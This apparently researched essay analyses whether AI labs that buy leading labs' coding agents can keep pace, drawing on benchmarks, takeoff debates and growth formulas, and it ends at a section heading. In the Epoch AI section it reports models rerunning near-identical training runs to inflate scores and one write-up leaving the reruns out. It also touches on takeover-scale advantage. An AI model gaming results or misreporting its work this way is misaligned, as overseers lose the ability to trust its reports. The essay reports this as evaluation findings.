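# Whether Follower AI Labs Can Automate Their Research with the Leaders' Commercial Tools

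## What the labs sell and why the buyer matters

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies with the strongest AI models sell these agents to programmers in every industry, and their own staff use them to build the next generation of models. Other companies that build AI models can buy the agents for their own programmers unless the seller refuses, so a leading lab may be speeding up its competitors' research. How much this matters depends on how much of AI research an agent can take over.

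Both companies have described the overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Paying ChatGPT customers got the finished model on the day it was announced. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the company's Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

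Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) pointed out that headlines saying "Codex built itself" went too far, since the jobs OpenAI listed resemble those that some other software firms already give to agents. If the agent helps OpenAI mainly with ordinary software work, a rival lab that buys it can get the same help.

### From language model to agent

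A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a lab tunes until the program predicts text well. The text includes computer code, and the model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On its own, a model can only produce text. If a programmer gives it a broken script, it produces a corrected version, but the programmer has to paste that in, run it and give the model the next error message. People at Anthropic used chatbots in roughly this way until 2025.

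A harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, takes over the pasting and running. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or start a test. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the model stops. The model and harness together are called an agent. Stronger models need less help from the harness. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness supplied extra tools, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, finished the game from screenshots alone.

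A coding agent carries out programming tasks that a person sets. A research agent also proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of research agents on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

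### How customers get access

The simplest way to buy an agent is by subscription. The customer pays a regular fee and uses the agent in an app, a terminal, a code editor or on the web. OpenAI's *Codex for Builders* (2025) also mentions use on a phone.

Heavier users go through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its replies. They pay by the token. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written at its launch, so a job in which an agent read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $30. The API is probably the more useful channel for an AI lab, because the lab can build its own harness and run many agents at once. The components sold are also close to those the seller's own developers use. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's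 statement to investors that the building blocks on its developer platform "are the same ones we use to build our own applications". Anthropic was describing how it builds applications, not models, so it did not promise that customers get everything its researchers have.

Other firms resell access to the labs' models. Code editors such as Cursor offer models from several labs under one subscription. Anthropic also earns revenue through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. All three companies train their own models. A lab that sells through an intermediary may know less about who is using its models, which makes it harder to refuse a particular buyer. But the lab can still have usage recorded. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires all traffic to be stored for 30 days, on other companies' services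 as well as its own.

According to Futurum Group, Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, so a leader that stopped selling coding agents altogether to keep them from rivals would give up a large business.

### The steps of building a model

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research, and AI agents now do some of both. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

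A lab starts by gathering text and code on a vast scale, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to keep. An agent can write the filtering programs and help researchers examine the data. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, used Codex to turn hypotheses about training data into interactive charts, which revealed patterns and prompted new training techniques.

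The next step is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in the data from the ones before it, and the training code adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Efficient code matters a lot here because a large run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect a real training run to go 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative than the size of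 the speedup alone.

All this runs on training infrastructure, which consists of the chips, the network between them, and the software that spreads a run across the cluster and restarts it after a failure. Faults are costly and tedious to trace. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two to three days of work. OpenAI says its infrastructure and performance engineering teams also use its agent, Codex, daily.

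Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a usable assistant or agent by training it further on good answers, human ratings and tasks that a program can mark. Much of the work is coding those tasks and the programs that mark them, and working out why the model's behaviour has changed. During the training of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the agent analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes and built tools that researchers used to compare the model's behaviour with that of earlier models.

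Labs test a model throughout its development. One OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote simple text-matching rules to identify clarifying questions, pleased or annoyed replies, and signs of progress. It then ran them over all the session logs and produced a report. OpenAI's engineers also used Codex to improve the harness in which customers would run the new model.

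Little of this is specific to the two companies, since any lab that trains large models has jobs that crash and logs that somebody must read. The agents' share of the work has grown fast. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work, mostly to fix errors and understand existing code. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. The share was about 90% on a looser standard, which counts large chunks of work done under close human direction. Anthropic wants other labs to publish the same measure, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier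 labs* presents alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

### Leaders, followers and the pace of research

Here, a leader is a lab with the strongest models at a given time, and a follower is a lab behind it that builds competing models. Labs move between these positions, so one that sells its tools to followers may be a customer itself a year later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, describes Anthropic as having gone through "a rough patch" in the practical quality of its models relative to its rivals' around the third quarter of 2026.

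The quantity that matters for the race between them is the research speed-up: how many times faster a lab's AI progress runs with agents than it would without them. It is much smaller than the figures for code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic itself regards this as almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked out what the eightfold figure might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and agents do nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model of production, a researcher's output then rises by

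8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The result hardly changes if code and other work replace each other more or less easily than the model assumes. But progress also depends on compute, the processing power available for experiments and training. Kwa takes over a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute held fixed, the research speed-up is

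2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8.

So eight times the code might yield somewhat less than twice the progress. The estimate could be too high, since agents may write longer code for the same job or code that isn't much needed. It could also be too low, because agents now help with more than coding. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the exponents are guesses, but the distinction between code and progress does not depend on their values.

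Even a modest speed-up could matter if only one lab had it. Faster research would bring the leader's next model sooner, and the better agent built on that model would speed up research again. A follower working at the old pace would fall steadily further behind, however small the initial lead. If the leader worked at twice the follower's pace for a year, it would add a year of the follower's work to its lead. Anthropic's plans depend on something like this. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share filing, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. By November 2026 the company thought a drastic acceleration was imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

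The feedback may be weaker than this, because speeding up one part of a process shifts the delay to the parts that have not sped up. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and compute may be another.

When the leader sells its agent, it is no longer the only lab that has one. The follower's research speeds up as well, and each better agent the leader sells speeds up both labs. This is the argument that commerce might keep the labs close together when automation would otherwise widen the gap between them.

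However, Anthropic acts as though its rivals' pace matters. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic sells the agent but withholds much of what it knows about its own acceleration. One plausible reading is that a lab needs more than the agent to get the full benefit.

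### Buying, speeding up and catching up

Whether sales keep followers close is really three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

A follower lab can often buy the leaders' tools, but with conditions. Some contracts forbid customers from using the service to build competing models, and some sellers exclude buyers based on their ownership or country. In 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models. A lab that one supplier refuses may find another, or use an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines.

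Most of the evidence so far on whether AI agents speed up research comes from the leaders and is about their own staff working in their own codebases, sometimes with models they had not yet released. A follower may gain less from the same agent. For instance, if its chips are already always busy, an agent that writes experiments faster mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run.

Commercial tools can speed up a follower's research without narrowing the gap. A follower can double its pace and still lose ground to a leader that has tripled its own, perhaps with a newer model than the one it sells. A leader with more compute has a further advantage. In the formula that Kwa uses, a lab with three times the compute moves about 1.6 times as fast as an otherwise equal rival, even if both run the same agent. If both labs speed up by the same factor, the follower has as much work left to do as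 before but finishes it sooner, so the gap shrinks when measured in months but not when measured in work.

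## How selling an agent changes the size of a lead

The argument that trade in tools keeps competitors close together is older than coding agents. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could race far ahead of the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about what a firm gains by keeping its best tools to itself.

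### A firm that keeps its tools

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes this help runs in a circle, so that better versions of A lead to better versions of B, which lead to better versions of A. UberTool has found a set of tools with an unusually tight circle and plans to spend millions improving them. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. An AI lab that used its coding agent only to build better coding agents would be following much the same plan.

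The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team on the project for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A firm that doesn't let outsiders use its tools goes without most of that community.

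Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outrun the world, but gave a different reason. A firm gets most of the progress it relies on from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by just 0.5%. Keeping the tool to itself gains the firm little, so it may as well sell the tool and give many others the same boost. He thought this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work now done outside the firm. The firm would then produce a growing share of the progress it uses, and each improvement would feed into the next.

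The gain depends on how much of the progress a lab uses is its own. A lab that made 30% of that progress would gain 15% from the same boost to its staff, thirty times as much as a lab that made 1%. Leading AI labs write their own training code and run their own experiments, so 1% is surely too low for them, but they also buy their chips and read other people's research. In a closing post, Hanson imagined many AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared components. AI as a whole might advance very quickly in that world, but Hanson found it hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead.

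Hanson also listed conditions that keep competitors close, and two of them apply to the sale of agents. One is information leaks, which let other competitors copy the best. The other is mutual dependence, because when firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers share in its gains. A leader that sells its agent to a follower is one of the follower's suppliers, so it earns more if the follower does well and uses the agent more.

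### Christiano's argument for trade

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the debate, presents Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the side that expects gradual change. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, made the argument about trade in reply to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

In the simple model of hoarding in Kokotajlo's post, each project makes innovations at some rate and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations therefore has the most to work with and innovates slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between them widens. This can happen even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster than the leader.

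For the gap to last, the leader has to keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo thought it could do both for about five years. An AI company leaks less than a whole country does. England, as Kokotajlo recalled, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out anyway. Investors or a parent company could cover the leader's losses, as DeepMind's parent was then doing for roughly a billion dollars a year.

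Christiano objected that the model leaves out trade. Firms routinely pay to use each other's private technology. A lab that sells access to its technology can spend the income on developing more. One that refuses has less money, falls behind in computing power, and ends up with less technology than competitors that trade among themselves. Even if every idea were public, labs would have to sell something to afford chips and other equipment from the rest of the economy. If the leader's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could get rich by selling products. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead of the others, but doubted that a single company would.

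Christiano roughly estimated the income at stake in a 2022 discussion, expecting that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. The central guess was about $1 trillion.

Kokotajlo conceded that if AI makes the economy grow very fast, the investors who can afford to fund a secretive lab one year will be poor the next compared with those who invested in labs that sell their AI. But a government could still keep a secretive lab going by taxing everyone else.

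Christiano's argument gives a leader a strong reason to sell to the economy at large, but not necessarily to rival labs, which are only a few of the possible customers. The computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out in the same 2019 discussion that a company could sell AI as a service without revealing how it works, and could add controls against using it for AI research. If the controls worked, the leader would collect nearly all the revenue without speeding up its rivals' research.

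### The lead in work and the lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the hoarding argument that none of the critics had noticed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that the argument mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world.) One lab can be ahead of another by a number of ideas or by a number of months, and one of these can grow while the other shrinks.

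Kokotajlo compares the labs to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. In Kokotajlo's model, the wind stands for public discoveries. An agent that both labs can use has a similar effect.

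The lead in work here means the gap measured in months of research at the pace before agents. The lead in time is the number of months the follower now needs to get to where the leader is today.

An illustrative example shows how the two come apart. A leader starts 6 months ahead and works at 1.5 times the old pace for a year, so it does 18 months' worth of work. A follower without agents does 12. The lead in work grows to

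6 + 18 − 12 = 12 months,

and since the follower still works at the old pace, the lead in time is 12 months as well. If the follower instead buys an older version of the leader's agent and works at 1.4 times the old pace, it does 16.8 months of work. The lead in work is then

6 + 18 − 16.8 = 7.2 months,

and the lead in time is

7.2 / 1.4 ≈ 5.1 months.

The lead in work has grown from 6 months to 7.2, but the follower could now reach the leader's position in about five months instead of six. The leader is still slightly faster, so the lead in work grows every month. But the follower now works 1.4 times as fast as before, and over a single year this speedup outweighs the added distance. The lead in time stays at or below 6 months as long as the follower's pace is at least 1.33. To stop the lead in work from growing, the follower would have to match the leader's pace of 1.5, which would reduce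 the lead in time to 4 months.

On the day the follower gets the agent, its lag in time drops from 6 months to 4.3, because it has the same work to do but does it faster. If it makes no further purchases, the leader's slightly faster pace widens the lag to 5.1 months after one year and 6 after two, and the lag keeps growing after that.

A follower that keeps receiving new agents can do better. Suppose the leader's agents keep improving, the labs are otherwise equal, and the follower gets each agent after a fixed release gap, the time between the leader's first internal use of a model and its sale to outsiders. If the release gap is shorter than the time by which the follower trails, the follower has a better agent than the leader had at the same stage of research, so it makes the next advances faster than the leader did. It catches up until it trails by exactly the release gap. If the release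 gap is longer, the follower falls further behind until it trails by that much.

The follower's gain in time also depends on continued access. If the leader in the example stopped selling after a year and the follower went back to its old pace, the lead in time would immediately rise from 5.1 months to 7.2. That is still much shorter than the 12-month lead the follower would face if it had never bought the agent, because it would keep the extra work it had done.

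The revenue that Christiano points to would hurt the follower here. If income from sales paid for enough extra chips to raise the leader's pace from 1.5 to 1.6, the lead after a year would be 8.4 months in work and 6 months in time, which is the same lead in time as at the start.

Which measure matters depends on what the labs are competing for. A customer willing to wait for a cheaper product needs the lead in time, which is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current model. But when two models compete on the same day, for example when one attacks a computer network and the other defends it, the lead in work is a better guide to how much more capable the leader's model is at that moment.

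Kokotajlo's original argument relied on something like the lead in work. It assumed that when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead is worth as much as a lead of 30 to 300 years would have been then. When a reader of the *Review* suggested that the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and thought this could probably form the basis of a better model. The correction still considerably weakens the case for hoarding. If the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead while everything speeds up tenfold is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the twentieth century.

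### The work that agents cannot do

The example assumed that an older agent is nearly as useful as the newest one, 1.4 against 1.5. There is a good reason why this might be so. Suppose an agent can do a share s of the work on a project and does it k times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose an agent can do half of a 100-hour project (s = 0.5). If it is four times as fast as people, its half takes 12.5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 62.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. An agent eight times as fast as people would cut the total to 56.25 hours, a speed-up of 1.78. Even an agent that finished its half instantly would give a speed-up of only 2.

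Here a follower whose agent is half as fast as the leader's gets about three-quarters of the leader's gain. If the leader's pace is 1.78 and the follower's is 1.6, instead of 1.5 and 1.4, an initial lead of 6 months grows after a year to about 8.1 months measured in work but shrinks to 5.1 months measured in time. The lead in time is almost the same as before.

Yudkowsky used this reasoning against Engelbart's hopes for the word processor. If a sixth of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, a machine that removed the struggle would make the writer 20% more productive. But if Engelbart had overestimated that share tenfold, the gain would be about 2%, since most of the labour lies in thinking of good sentences and arguments. Hanson doubted that the gains from computers were so small and asked whether office workers with modern tools were only 10% more productive than those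 of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the gains that mattered were those used to make still better tools, and that office work was a poor example.

The formula treats coding and all other work as needed in fixed proportions, so code beyond what a project needs doesn't help. This is stricter than the model behind Kwa's estimate in the previous section, in which extra code can substitute for some of the other work. Real research probably lies somewhere between the two. A team that can produce code easily can try more variants of an idea and spend less time deciding which to try, but somebody still has to interpret the results.

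The lead grows much more if the newer agent can do more kinds of work. Suppose the leader's agent does 80% of the work at eight times human speed, while the one on sale still does half of it at four times human speed. The leader's speed-up is then 3.3 and the follower's is still 1.6. After a year, the lead has grown from 6 months to nearly 27 months measured in work, or about 17 months measured in time. So a new agent that takes over a task people used to do, such as choosing the next experiment, can matter more than one that does the old tasks twice as fast.

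Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about whether new abilities arrive in small steps or large ones. Yudkowsky argued that a system with nearly all of its successor's technology may have far less effect. He estimated that chimpanzees share at least 95% of the design of the human brain, yet they have not had 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for this kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers work hard to make each system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. A follower with an older agent would be a little slower than the leader if abilities arrive in small steps, but unable to do some of the leader's work at all if they arrive in large ones. The next section covers tests of what agents can do in AI research, which give some idea of s and k.

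### When computing power is scarce

Even an agent that could do everything a researcher does would not give a lab more chips. AI researchers learn mainly from experiments, which need computing power no matter how quickly someone writes the code. Yudkowsky noticed a similar limit in 2008. A firm that buys its chips from Intel and its power from the electric company does not make the chips faster or the power cheaper by improving its own software.

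A simple formula treats research labour L, which includes the work of agents, and compute K as equally important and hard to exchange for each other:

progress = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

A lab with research labour L = 1 and compute K = 1 progresses at a pace of 1. If agents quadruple its research labour, the pace rises to 1/(0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6. A lab with a quarter of the compute (K = 0.25) starts at 0.4. The same agents raise its pace to 1/(0.125 + 2) ≈ 0.47, only 1.18 times what it was.

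Suppose, again for illustration, that these are the leader and the follower, and that the leader is 6 months ahead at its own old pace. Before either has agents, the follower would need 15 months to make up the difference. After the leader has used agents for a year, the follower would need 51 months if it has not bought them and about 42 if it has. Buying them is worthwhile, but the follower's lag still nearly triples.

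A follower that buys its agents through an API has a small advantage because the agents run on someone else's chips. The follower can keep its own chips for experiments, while the leader has to divide its chips among experiments, its own agents and its customers. But the money the follower spends on the API could have gone towards more chips of its own.

The result changes if research labour can replace compute. Researchers with plenty of time can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models first and stopping unpromising runs early. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, L^0.55 × K^0.45, which Kwa used, has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were infinite, labour and compute would be fully interchangeable and progress would depend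 only on their sum. The table shows what happens in each case when agents quadruple a lab's research labour.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Progress | Gain for a lab with K = 1 | Gain for a lab with K = 0.25 | Labour that a lab with K = 0.25 needs to reach a pace of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K) | 1.6 times | 1.18 times | No amount is enough |
| Fairly easily | L^0.55 × K^0.45 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
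| Completely | 0.5L + 0.5K | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | 1.75 |

In the first row, the lab with more chips gains more from agents. In the second, agents speed up both labs by the same factor, and in the third, the lab with fewer chips gains more. The last column shows how much of the gap extra labour can close. With Greenblatt's exponents, a lab with a quarter of the other's compute needs about three times the research labour to keep up, if the other lab has no agents. With the stricter formula, even an unlimited number of agents would not get it past half the other lab's pace.

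Greenblatt's formula can't be used to decide which row is right, because it already assumes an elasticity of 1. Past growth is not much help in checking that assumption. Labs have tended to add staff and chips together, so it is hard to tell how they would have done with much more of only one. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about this as well. Christiano thought that AI progress comes mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, while Kokotajlo gave more weight to a small number of very able people talking to each other. If Christiano is right, a follower with few chips has less to gain from a bought agent, even if the leader sells it without restrictions.

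Agents can also get more useful work from a lab's existing chips, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests on code for training small models. This helps most where chips are scarcest. In the strict formula, if agents have already quadrupled both labs' research labour, doubling the useful work from each chip speeds up research by a further 1.7 times at the lab with K = 1 and 1.9 times at the lab with K = 0.25. The follower would then do better to have its agents fix wasteful training code before they work on new experiments, although a lab that has always been short of chips may have little waste left to remove.

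## How much of AI research a bought agent can do

The agents on sale in 2026 can do almost all the coding in a research project. The best of them also choose experiments more efficiently than human experts on small problems with a clear score, but they do much worse on broad questions that have no score. Independent researchers have tested both kinds of work with models that any customer could buy, so their results apply more directly to a follower lab than the leaders' figures about their own staff do.

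### Choosing the next experiment

Once a team has settled on a problem, it has to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models make these decisions compared with people. The model under test only described each experiment in words, to keep this skill separate from coding. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) and sent back a report. Each run ended when the experiments had used 40 hours on the chip or five days had passed. The eight tasks included selecting training data, pretraining language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

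Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same coding agent and limits but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If that expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model took 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its multiplier is based on the other seven. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

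A multiplier on compute is worth most to a lab that is short of chips. In Greenblatt's rough formula, where the pace of progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, a lab that got 2.3 times as much out of its experiments would move

2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45

times as fast. That assumes that all the lab's experiments resemble the ones in the test, which they don't. Scoring a solution in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes and gives a reliable answer, and everything fits on one chip. Researchers at a lab often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance. The comparison is also hard on the model, since the experts had been able to see their scores.

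The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Neither the experts nor the agents invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% altered a known component. A few days with one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so these results are weak evidence about whether agents can have new ideas.

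The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final solutions, regardless of the compute used, still doubles about every 14.6 months. Newer models therefore reach a good solution much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions is improving more slowly.

If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a follower that gets each agent three months after the leader will have half the leader's multiplier. It may be able to make up some of the difference by paying for more tokens. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, which raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%. That gain is equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress, but the confidence interval for the factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no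 gain.

A customer doesn't need the two-agent arrangement either. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it designed the experiments and wrote the code itself in Claude Code, at roughly half the cost.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test that leaves more to the agent than TasteVal, which supplies the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time. The models had to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong technique that humans had recently invented. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

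GPT‑5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress, and their reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A lab using these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up the time of the people the agents are supposed to free.

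The comparison is demanding because SDPO worked, whereas many human attempts to invent a method fail. Epoch has also tried the comparison with only this one method. A second part of the test bears directly on followers, who often want to reproduce a method that somebody else has found. Two newer models, GPT‑6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither got the method's full benefit. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

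In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no target score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

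The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in directions similar to the authors', but tested their ideas on small datasets that they invented or picked by hand. Within ten hours, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

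Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the harness had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again. Stronger agents have come out since, so these results are better evidence of which parts of research are hard for agents than of what the newest agents can do.

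An agent's ability to choose research questions is harder to test, because people disagree about what is worth studying. In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model predicts which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time, so an answer that differs from them is not always wrong.

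A lab's researchers can supply some of this judgement by picking the question, defining a score and checking the results, which leaves the agent with the work it does best. A follower with capable researchers could therefore benefit considerably from a bought agent, but it could not yet replace those researchers with one.

### People working with agents

METR has tried to measure the gain more directly, with randomised trials of people at work. Its first trial randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Using the tools of early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them faster.

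METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. They were probably the ones who gained the most from it, so losing them made the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and developers who ran several agents at once were hard to time. Becker and colleagues thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but considered their data very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown measured in 2025 is therefore out of date, and no later trial has produced a reliable figure for how much faster or slower developers work with AI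 than without it.

The newest trial avoids the problem by giving everyone an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

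This comparison doesn't show how much either group gained from having AI at all, but it is the more useful one for the race between labs, because a follower with an older agent competes with a leader that has a newer one. The figures in the previous section's worked example were 1.4 for the older agent and 1.5 for the newer, a much smaller difference. Making a script faster suits agents unusually well because every attempt gets a clear score, so the newer model's advantage across a whole research programme is probably smaller than 1.8.

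The choice of supplier may matter too. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains its own models, had several agents compete on a research task without internet access. Depending on the model, the agents differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. As in TasteVal, no agent came up with a fundamentally new method.

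### What the leaders report about their own pace
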